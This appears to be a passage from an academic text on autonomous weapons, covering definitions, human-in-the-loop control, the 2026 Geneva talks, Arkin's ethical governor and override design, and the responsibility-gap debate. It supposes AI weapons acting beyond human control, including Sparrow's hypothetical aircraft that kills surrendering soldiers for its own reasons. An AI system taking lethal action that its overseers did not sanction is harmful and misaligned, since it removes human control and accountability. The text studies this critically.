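| NIST, 2004: accomplishes its mission without human intervention | Doubtful, as it does no planning | Fully autonomous within its defined scope | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous, unless it counts as a missile |
| Pentagon roadmap, 2007: unmanned vehicle, operated remotely or autonomously | Excluded by name | Not a vehicle | Included | Unclear, as cruise missiles are excluded |
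| Lin and colleagues, 2008: no external control after activation, in some areas | Fits the wording, but is not a robot | Autonomous | Autonomous in some navigation | Autonomous |
| Defense Science Board, 2012: automatic or self-governing within programmed boundaries | Automatic, but nobody supervises it | Autonomous in firing | Autonomous in navigation | Autonomous in search and attack |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023: selects and engages targets after activation | Outside the policy | Autonomous, under supervision | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
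| Red Cross: selects targets and applies force without human intervention | Fits the wording | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |

The definitions differ most on the mine. The Red Cross wording covers it because the pressure switch is a sensor and a certain weight is enough to identify a target. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines because of a decision about what the policy should cover, not a view about how mines work. Everyone agrees that the Predator flies partly by itself and that a person decides whether to fire, but they disagree, for the most part, about which function matters.

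### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the target. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself but a person is watching and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time, or nobody is watching.

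"In the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe degrees of operator control over a single decision. A Predator's operator is in the loop for firing, and a Phalanx crew that watches the gun in automatic mode is on the loop. An officer decides to launch the loitering munition in the table, but people are out of the loop once it is in flight.

A hypothetical example shows why armed forces move a person from in the loop to on it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. If the gun has to open fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. A sailor who needs 10 seconds to approve each target can deal with one missile but not with three that arrive together. In automatic mode the gun can fire at all three without waiting for approval, but the sailor has an average of only 5 seconds per missile to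 notice a mistake, such as a friendly aircraft, and stop the gun.

Being on the loop can therefore mean little in practice. Lin and colleagues asked in 2008 whether a supervisor could override a robot's decision to fire, and how much time the system would have to allow for this. Any delay long enough for careful thought reduces the speed that made the automatic mode attractive.

The Pentagon's use of these terms is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the document, a human in the loop currently initiates actions. It anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous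 systems.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's artificial intelligence does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response and the passage in the document can both be true, because the official was describing present systems and the passage concerns future ones. But the meaning of the official's statement depends on which decisions count as critical. If approving a list of targets in the morning counts as critical and each of the day's strikes does not, a human could be in the loop by this standard and never see a target before the weapon hits it.

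### Meaningful human control

A human in the loop does not guarantee good control. An operator who approves a target every few seconds, with only a blurred picture to go on, is formally in the loop but does little more than press a button. An officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic mode in an empty stretch of sea, after checking that no aircraft are due, understands fairly well what the gun will do, even without approving each shot.

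The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and campaigners and diplomats use it. There is no agreed definition, but most accounts include similar conditions. The people responsible should understand how the weapon works and what is likely to trigger it. They should know enough about the place where they use it to predict its effects. They should also limit the area and duration of its use, and be able to intervene if something goes wrong.

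Several of these conditions concern what people do before activation. Under Lin and colleagues' 2008 definition, none of that is external control, so a weapon can be autonomous and still be under meaningful human control if people have restricted it tightly enough beforehand. The sentry gun on its single night by the fence might meet most of the conditions, but it would fail if the officer could not stop it from shooting a lost child. The loitering munition would do worse the longer it flew, because the officer who launched it would know less and less about who was near the radar.

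The Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement", which is a looser requirement than "meaningful human control". Somebody can exercise judgement once, in deciding to launch a weapon, and have no control over it afterwards. "Meaningful" is vague too, and a government could claim that almost any procedure satisfies it. Still, unlike the loop terms alone, "meaningful human control" directs attention to whether the person can understand and affect the outcome.

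### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states take decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Anyone who uses them must, for example, distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need their own rules, and whether those rules should be legally binding.

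The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that on the last night delegates argued over a few words until after four on Saturday morning.

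They settled on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

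The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such rules, a navy could probably keep its Phalanx guns for use against missiles, but the South Korean army could not leave its sentry guns in automatic mode. The loitering munition that targets radars would be a harder case, because people usually operate the radars.

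The compromise is progress because it moves the talks from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but the talks still require consensus. Any of the three countries that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028. InfoCom mentions observers and former military officials who think states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the existing UN framework. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, banning them in a separate 1997 treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel never joined.

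## Rules of war inside the robot: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, whose motor schemas and AuRA architecture helped to found behaviour-based robotics, worked on making autonomous weapons comply with the existing laws of war while diplomats discussed new rules. He proposed to build the laws into the robot's controller so that the limits would still apply when no operator was there to impose them. In his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he calls this system an artificial "conscience". He had suggested the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

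### Better than soldiers

Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them. He does not expect these robots to behave perfectly. As he explains in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, they only have to break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances, and fewer civilians would then die. He adds in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that armies might even have a moral duty to use such robots.

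Arkin has several reasons for thinking that a robot could do better. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It need not have emotions such as anger and fear. It can combine readings from many sensors faster than a person can. He thinks a robot could also avoid the human habit of ignoring information that contradicts expectations, which he believes contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship Vincennes in 1988. A robot that accompanied soldiers could also report their crimes.

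Arkin's evidence on how soldiers behave comes mainly from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

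These figures are disturbing, but they cover attitudes and admitted mistreatment. They include no rate of unlawful killing to compare a robot's against. They also come from a war against insurgents, whereas Arkin proposes using his robots in the near future only in narrow situations in wars between states.

Arkin also cites a claim by the army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 per cent of 400 men interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures. If the figures are right, they support Arkin's case but also weaken it, because reluctance to kill restrains human soldiers and a robot would not have it.

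The advantage of not having to protect oneself does not require an autonomous robot either, since the operator of a Predator drone is in no danger from the people on the ground. Arkin replies that such operators have still killed civilians wrongly, but this shows only that they too need better safeguards.

### From stimulus to permitted response

Arkin's formal description, like his motor schemas, starts with behaviours that map stimuli to responses. The controller combines these responses into one overall response, ρ (rho). P is the set of all responses the robot could make.

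Some of these responses are lethal, and only some of the lethal ones are ethical, by which Arkin means consistent with the laws of war and the army's orders. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the requirement on the robot as:

ρ ∉ P(l-unethical)

The robot must never carry out an unethical lethal response. If the controller produces one, the system replaces it with the null response, which is to do nothing, or with an acceptable alternative.

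Suppose a robot could drive away, photograph a tank, fire at a tank in an open field, or fire at a soldier who is surrendering. Driving away and taking a photograph are not lethal, so the requirement does not restrict them. Firing at the soldier is lethal and unethical. Firing at the tank may be permitted, but Arkin does not think permission alone justifies it.

Arkin therefore uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on a given mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it must leave a tank alone if nobody has ordered it to attack tanks.

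### How the governor decides

The program that enforces this requirement is the ethical governor, which Arkin named after the governor of a steam engine. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and checks every lethal response before the robot carries it out. In the language of subsumption, it works like inhibition, since it can block a command from the rest of the controller. Its decision has the form:

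permission to fire = no prohibition applies AND an obligation applies AND the expected damage is acceptable

The governor first needs evidence, which one module produces by turning sensor readings, the proposed response and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone". A kill zone is an area where the commander has allowed attacks. The module puts these statements in a shared store and recalculates them each time the controller proposes a lethal response.

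A second module compares the evidence with the constraints. Each constraint has a description in English, a record of where it comes from, and a logical form that the program can test. The prohibition on attacks near cultural sites, for example, has the logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The first term means the robot has identified the target as an enemy, and the second means the target is near a protected site. If both are true, the prohibition applies and the robot is not allowed to fire.

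If the constraints allow an attack, a third module estimates the damage to civilians and buildings. It searches the available weapons and release positions, and compares the expected damage with the military importance of the target. A final module either passes the command to the weapon or blocks it. When it blocks an attack, the governor reports to the planner and the human commander which constraint was responsible.

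### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to find and kill enemy forces came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The group had set the aircraft's controller to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have an attack to stop.

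The controller proposed an attack. According to the governor's evidence, the aircraft had identified the target, which was in the kill zone and near the cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. Because attacks near cultural sites were prohibited, the governor blocked the weapon and reported the reason, without needing to estimate the damage.

The scenario was based on a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor therefore reproduced a choice that people had already made. The simulation showed that the program could apply a rule correctly, but it could not support the claim that a robot would do better than people.

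In a second scenario, the process got as far as the damage estimate. The aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. It was under an obligation to attack convoys, but the target was rated only 2 out of 5 for importance, which allowed only low damage to civilians. The program found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the attack.

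The program did not necessarily find the least harmful attack. It started with the most effective weapon and moved to a weaker one only if it could find no acceptable position for the first. In the group's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the program did not consider it once it had found an acceptable position for the bomb.

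Neither scenario tested whether a real camera could distinguish soldiers from mourners, or whether the damage estimates were accurate. Nobody flew the governor on an armed aircraft. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and says it is far from a system an army could use.

### Guilt as a number

The governor can also make mistakes, so Arkin's group added a program that reduces the robot's choice of weapons when an attack goes wrong. After each attack, it compares the damage the robot observes with the damage it predicted. Civilian and friendly deaths, and unexpectedly severe damage, can add to a variable called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not feel anything. In simplified notation, the increase is:

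added guilt = a × (b − t)

Here b is a weighted sum of the casualties and damage, t is a threshold set before the mission, and a is a number between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the robot loses its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it can only do unarmed work such as reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

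The value of a is lower for more important missions. In one simulation it was 0.75, and the maximum guilt was 100. If b − t were 40, the robot's guilt would rise by 30. On a more important mission with a at 0.25, the same deaths would add only 10, so the robot would keep its weapons longer. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily for the demonstration, but the formula still includes the controversial moral judgement that the same deaths should produce less guilt when the mission is more important.

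### The responsibility advisor

A commander still has to decide whether to send the robot out. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a program meant to make the commander's responsibility explicit beforehand.

The operator first enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training. If the system accepts these, the operator selects a mission that a superior has already approved. The program then shows each obligation in plain language, together with similar cases from the news, and the operator must confirm each one. The program next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the constraints to the governor.

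The group built only part of this system. To test it, an experimenter pretended to be an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions. One was based on the funeral, and the other on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one they had wounded. The program displayed the appropriate warnings in both cases. The test did not show whether a real commander would read the warnings carefully or act differently because of them. The group planned further experiments to find out whether the advisor made users more likely to obey the law.

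### Overriding the governor

The design also includes an override, which reverses the governor's decision:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | The robot can fire |
| Fire | On | The robot cannot fire |

Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must separately authorise the robot to fire against the governor's decision. The operator first has to read and acknowledge each prohibition that the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving an explanation.

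Taken literally, the table contains a dangerous flaw. If the governor permits an attack, the operator can switch on the override to stop it. But if a civilian then walks into view, the governor changes its decision to "do not fire", and the override reverses that too, allowing the robot to fire. A stop command should prevent firing whatever the governor decides, which is how Arkin and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the paper.

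They justify the override with the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a leader may break the laws of war to prevent an imminent catastrophe but must accept the guilt for doing so. They think only humans should make this decision. They also say it may be wiser to leave out the power to permit a forbidden attack, so that the system can err only by not firing.

### What people thought of lethal robots

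For the project's first year, Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, surveyed opinion online in 2007. They analysed 430 responses. Of these people, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and 116 had none of these. The survey asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's direct control, and an autonomous robot that could decide for itself to use lethal force. These are the percentages who found each acceptable:

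| Use | Soldier | Robot under direct control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six military roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| Average of situations that involve killing | 68 | 56 | 33 |

People accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance almost as readily as a soldier, but most did not want it to kill. When asked who would be to blame if an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 per cent assigned significant responsibility to senior military authorities, 71 per cent to the robot's designer and 41 per cent to the robot itself.

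Two-thirds thought robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, which is more demanding than Arkin's test. Soldiers are already supposed to obey the laws of war all the time, so a robot that broke them a little less often than soldiers do could still fall short of the standard set for them.

In addition, 69 per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start. This matters because Arkin's test compares rates. If soldiers killed unlawfully in 2 of every 100 engagements and robots in only 1, but robots led armies to fight three times as many engagements, unlawful killings would rise by half.

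The sample does not represent any country's population. People volunteered after seeing advertisements in places such as robotics newsletters and magazines, and only 11 per cent of them were women, according to Arkin. The researchers also contacted 268 state legislators and other politicians directly, and 13 replied. Many of the people who quit the survey did so when they reached the questions about lethal roles, so the results may overstate support for lethal robots. The order of preference, from soldier to controlled robot to autonomous robot, is more convincing than the exact percentages, because it appeared in all four groups when Moshkina and Arkin averaged the results across roles.

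### Sharkey's objection

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. A camera or heat sensor may help a robot detect a person, but not tell whether that person is fighting, especially when fighters do not wear uniforms. Soldiers often have to judge this from what people are doing and what they seem to intend. The law does not give programmers a usable description of a civilian, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants.

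Sharkey also objects that Arkin's governor relies on another program for the hardest judgement, which is whether a target is an enemy. If that program labels a target wrongly, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack on a civilian.

Even a good program could make this mistake often. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and a program labels 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. It will label about 10 fighters as enemies, but also about 50 civilians, so roughly five out of six people it labels as enemies will be civilians. A robot that allowed for the small number of fighters could identify almost no one as a fighter with confidence, so it would hardly ever fire. It would be safe, but of little use as a weapon in the town.

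Arkin and colleagues admit that accurate discrimination is beyond current technology in most situations. They expect robots to surpass people at this eventually, through better sensors, faster computers and information from many viewpoints. Until then, a robot that is not certain enough should hold its fire and move to get a better view.

Arkin also replies that critics can't prove something impossible just by saying so, and he cites supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars as counterexamples. This is true, but it doesn't show that better sensors would reveal a person's intentions. His proposal to restrict the robots to narrow situations, alongside human soldiers, is a much better answer. A robot that attacks only tanks in an empty desert needs far less understanding of people. But it would also have fewer chances to protect civilians from mistreatment, which is Arkin's justification for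 the project.

### Turning law into logic

Some of the governor's prohibitions look simple because its designers have already interpreted the law. Somebody must turn "near a cultural landmark" into a distance, give the program a list of landmarks, and decide whether a cemetery belongs on it. The law also has exceptions, so a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy, though normally only after a warning.

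Proportionality is harder still, because the law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage but gives no common unit for measuring the two. Arkin's prototype used a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of damage. People had to fill in the table and assign the target its level before the program could look up the answer. If a commander had raised the convoy's importance from 2 to 3, the same program would have allowed medium damage instead of only low.

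In an interview with Robohub, Arkin says the logic does not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. That is plausible for a rule against leaving the kill zone, but not for proportionality. Elsewhere he is more cautious. His list of daunting problems starts with turning international law and battlefield ethics into a form that a machine can use. He also wants the constraints tested before they are used, since badly worded rules of engagement have caused needless deaths even among human soldiers.

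Arkin supports a moratorium on these weapons until they meet international standards. He considers a ban premature and probably impossible to enforce, though he says he is not against one in principle. A moratorium fits his argument well if those standards require tests with real sensors and real people, as well as correct reasoning from labels that someone else has supplied.

### The designer in the operator's place

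The governor replaces operator control with designer control. Nobody approves each shot, but lawyers and programmers have written the prohibitions, and the commander has chosen the kill zones and how important each target is. In a paper for the United Nations, Arkin says that autonomy, as roboticists use the word, means handing decisions to a machine that a person has programmed in advance. When such a robot refuses an unlawful order, as he thinks it should, it follows its designers' rules rather than its operator.

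Designers can consider a rule calmly, ask lawyers about it and test it many times, which a frightened soldier cannot do. Arkin's group also ruled out letting the robot change its constraints through learning during a mission, so that the operator could know them before the mission began. But designers cannot see the particular situation in which the robot will use their rule, and one badly written constraint can cause every robot that has it to make the same wrongful attack.

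However, a governor could also check the shots that a human drone operator wanted to take and block any that broke a rule. Arkin's group proposes a weaker check, in which the system warns an operator who is in direct control and requires a second pull of the trigger before an attack that appears unlawful. A veto could protect the mourners at the funeral from an operator's mistake, as it protected them from the simulated controller, and the operator could still decline to fire at someone the robot had wrongly labelled an enemy.

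## Who is responsible for a robot that no one is controlling

A robot with Arkin's governor could still kill someone unlawfully, for example because another program had labelled a civilian as an enemy. No person would have chosen the victim or pulled a trigger. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. It has three premises and a conclusion:

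1. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
2. Nobody controls or foresees what an autonomous robot does.
3. The robot itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the robot does.

Sparrow, a philosopher, concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically do so, and he thinks this is part of what makes anti-personnel mines wrong.

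### From candles to robot dogs

Matthias begins with ordinary products. The buyer learns what a product will do from the manufacturer's manual or from common knowledge, and this gives the buyer control over it. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down their house, they are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns can behave in ways its manual does not describe. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, but the operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive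 waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that starts galloping to save battery power and injures a child.

He thinks programmers have lost control in stages. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect every instruction and correct it. The programmer of a neural network can only test it from the outside, because the network stores what it has learned in many connection strengths that nobody can read directly. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. Tests are then a less reliable guide to its future behaviour, because it may go on changing after the sale and has to make mistakes to learn. A mobile robot may also be out of its maker's sight when something goes wrong.

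Sparrow's example is an aircraft, controlled by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft made no error and had full knowledge of the situation. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about this risk, or if the machine had learned to make choices they could not predict. He compares them with parents whose children have left home. The officer who sent the aircraft did not determine what it would attack, and no one can punish the aircraft.

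### Whether responsibility requires control

The premise that people are responsible only for what they could control or foresee is plausible if it includes what they could control earlier. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it hits a cyclist, but he is responsible if he knew how tired he was when he set off. People also don't have to foresee the particular harm to be responsible for it. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is responsible for the injuries they cause, even though he does not know whom he will hit.

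Matthias mentions this kind of responsibility but sets it aside. In one footnote, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but calls this a different point. In another, he dismisses statistics, such as a finding that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But statistics are often very relevant to blame. If a manufacturer knows that one of its lifts will probably injure somebody each year, its managers have made a choice about that risk, even though they cannot name the victim.

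His better argument is that society needs learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. If a risk is worth taking and nobody was careless, perhaps nobody is to blame for the harm. He says that when a remotely steered Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm, society accepts the loss without looking for a culprit. That is reasonable for a vehicle, but it would be much harder to justify to the family of a soldier whom a robot shot while he was surrendering, because they never shared in the benefits and the army could probably have used another weapon.

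### No operator, or nobody in control

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that nobody controls an autonomous robot. Most military definitions of an autonomous weapon rule out only an operator's control over targeting after activation, so designers and commanders may still control a great deal. Thomas Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) gives the example of the Phalanx gun, which can fire by itself only into a "kill box", a space fixed in advance where civilians are not allowed. The people who set the limits of that space and switched the gun to automatic decided much of what it could shoot at, so calling the gun autonomous does not mean that nobody controlled it.

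At first, Sparrow is careful to avoid this confusion. He writes that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions, and compares them with long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery to fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow's argument is about future machines that have something like beliefs, desires and values, and whose actions reflect ends of their own. He cites several writers, including Rodney Brooks, as evidence that such machines may be coming. But the robots Brooks built were autonomous in a much weaker sense; Herbert, for example, did not choose its goal of collecting cans.

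Sparrow then conflates the two senses, writing as if weapons will move gradually from the weaker to the stronger as they become "more autonomous". A missile that can search for ten hours without an operator is more autonomous, in the engineer's sense, than one that can search for one hour, but it is no closer to having ends of its own. The officer is no less responsible for the longer flight and, if anything, should take more care, because more can change on the ground in ten hours.

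Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who study the ethics of technology, object that writers on military robots use autonomy as a metaphor and treat it as a black box, drawing conclusions from the word without looking at what engineers have built. Their *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) lists several things computer scientists mean by autonomy: a high level of automation, the ability to find a way around using a model of the surroundings, or simply a programmed response to sensor readings. In moral philosophy, autonomy involves free will and intention, so a conclusion about responsibility that follows from that meaning may not follow from the engineer's. For example, some drones can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it by themselves, but this is very different from choosing targets. An operator may still have to watch the drone and understand its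 condition in case something unusual happens.

Johnson and Noorman therefore recommend looking at the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules in which a robot works. They describe a hospital robot that finds its own way to patients. Engineers have to test it, buyers have to check that it fits the hospital's procedures, and the hospital has to train the staff who use it. If the robot knocked a patient over, an investigator who considered only the robot and its operator would miss most of the people who might be at fault. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), Noorman adds that the people involved continually negotiate who counts as responsible. This describes what happens well, but powerful people can negotiate their way out of blame they deserve.

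In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber trace ideas of autonomy from early cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves by feedback, to machine learning in behaviour-based robotics. They aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons further. They regard this automation as something people are doing and could stop, rather than as an inevitable advance.

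In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for the Geneva talks, Suchman (2016) quotes a Pentagon planning document whose wording is close to Bekey's. The document describes autonomous systems as ones that "do not require outside control" but follow laws and strategies that direct their behaviour. Suchman points out that a machine's designers must specify unambiguously when it should take each action, whereas a soldier can follow a much vaguer order by judging what it requires in a situation its author never imagined. She concludes that autonomy is best understood as a capacity of particular arrangements of people and machines, and that the important question is whether a given arrangement allows people to remain responsible.

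Suchman, Johnson and Noorman are right about where to look for the people responsible, but an investigator may still find nobody who did anything seriously wrong, because a series of small, reasonable decisions can produce a dangerous weapon. Hellström notes that it can be hard to blame any one of the hundreds of people who may have programmed a robot.

### When designers cannot foresee what happens

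Sparrow's case is much stronger for weapons that learn. Suppose designers confine a robot to one valley and program it to attack only people who carry weapons. If the robot keeps learning what a weapon looks like during its mission, its later attacks will depend partly on the people and objects it meets. The designers may be unable to predict what it will do within the limits they set. Hellström mentions emergent behaviour as a further difficulty, and he doubts that describing such possibilities in the product specification would settle who is responsible.

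Testing is only a partial solution. Suchman recalls a distinction the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a computer-controlled defence against nuclear missiles. Simulations can show that a program follows its specification, but they cannot guarantee that the specification will suit a real war. To be confident of that, engineers would need repeated trials in very similar conditions, and they cannot stage a war to get them. Suchman's argument gives Sparrow some support, because although people write a weapon's rules, they may have to do so without knowing what the rules will lead to.

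Keeping a human in the loop does not fully solve the problem either. Sparrow describes research on a system that displays nearby aircraft to a fighter pilot as icons, which a computer has labelled as friend or foe. If the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down, the pilot made the final decision but had little chance of making a better one.

Johnson and Noorman argue persuasively that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to use machines without knowing how they would behave, not because the machines are complex. An officer who cannot predict a weapon's targets can still know that it is unpredictable, and that is a strong reason not to launch it near civilians. Sparrow's own conclusion that it is wrong to use such a weapon also implies that we can blame whoever uses it, at least for that decision.

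The same is true of child soldiers, with whom Sparrow compares these robots. He thinks children are independent enough that their commanders do not control what they do, but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. Even so, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of recruiting children and using them in combat. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he controlled any shot a child fired. Sparrow could reply that the conviction leaves nobody responsible for the killings those children committed. This gap is real, but it is much narrower than his argument suggests, because the person who armed the children is still responsible for the serious crime of sending them to fight.

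### Whether the robot could be responsible

Sparrow argues that we can hold a robot responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Cutting a robot's wages or destroying it would not be enough. We would have to be able to feel sorry for the robot, and to think we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But a robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier.

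Robillard (2017) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. It does seem odd that a robot's choices could be real enough to excuse the officer without making the robot responsible. Child soldiers show that this is possible, since a ten-year-old makes real choices without being fully responsible for them. But a child has fears, wishes and some understanding of death. Sparrow would have to show that a weapon could have enough of these to excuse its commander, and a program's unpredictability is not evidence of any of them.

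The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite view, that future robots could be responsible and open to blame. It argues that a robot cannot work well among people unless it learns from their criticism. To do so, the robot would need what the essay calls machine guilt, an internal state that represents an action as wrong, records how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its later choices. It would not need to feel pain. Machine guilt might well make the robot safer, but a mechanic who adjusts a car's brakes after a crash also makes the car safer without punishing it. A victim's relative who wants the wrongdoer to understand what they did would not get that from the robot's revised program.

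People may blame robots whether or not it makes sense. Hellström predicts that they will do so more as robots gain "autonomous power", the amount and level of action, interaction and decision that a robot can manage on its own. A land mine is fully autonomous but has little autonomous power, because it can only explode when triggered. In a 1995 study that he cites, 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In a later experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked for confirmation. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot named Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Sixty-five per cent of participants considered it at least somewhat accountable, whereas none thought this of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly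 controlling Robovie, so people can easily blame a robot for what its controllers do.

Hellström stresses that an inclination to blame robots does not justify blaming them. He wants researchers to study this inclination so that designers can reduce it where it is unwelcome, and he cites evidence that people blame robots less when the robots explain their behaviour. But he thinks blame might make more sense for a robot that learned from it. Even then, its commander would not necessarily be less to blame, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people and machines have to divide.

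### Accepting responsibility in advance

Arkin answers Sparrow by having the operator formally accept responsibility before the mission, through Arkin's group's advisor program. If something goes wrong, investigators at least know where to start. Sparrow had already considered making the officer responsible and thought it unfair, because the officer might take the blame for something they could not control.

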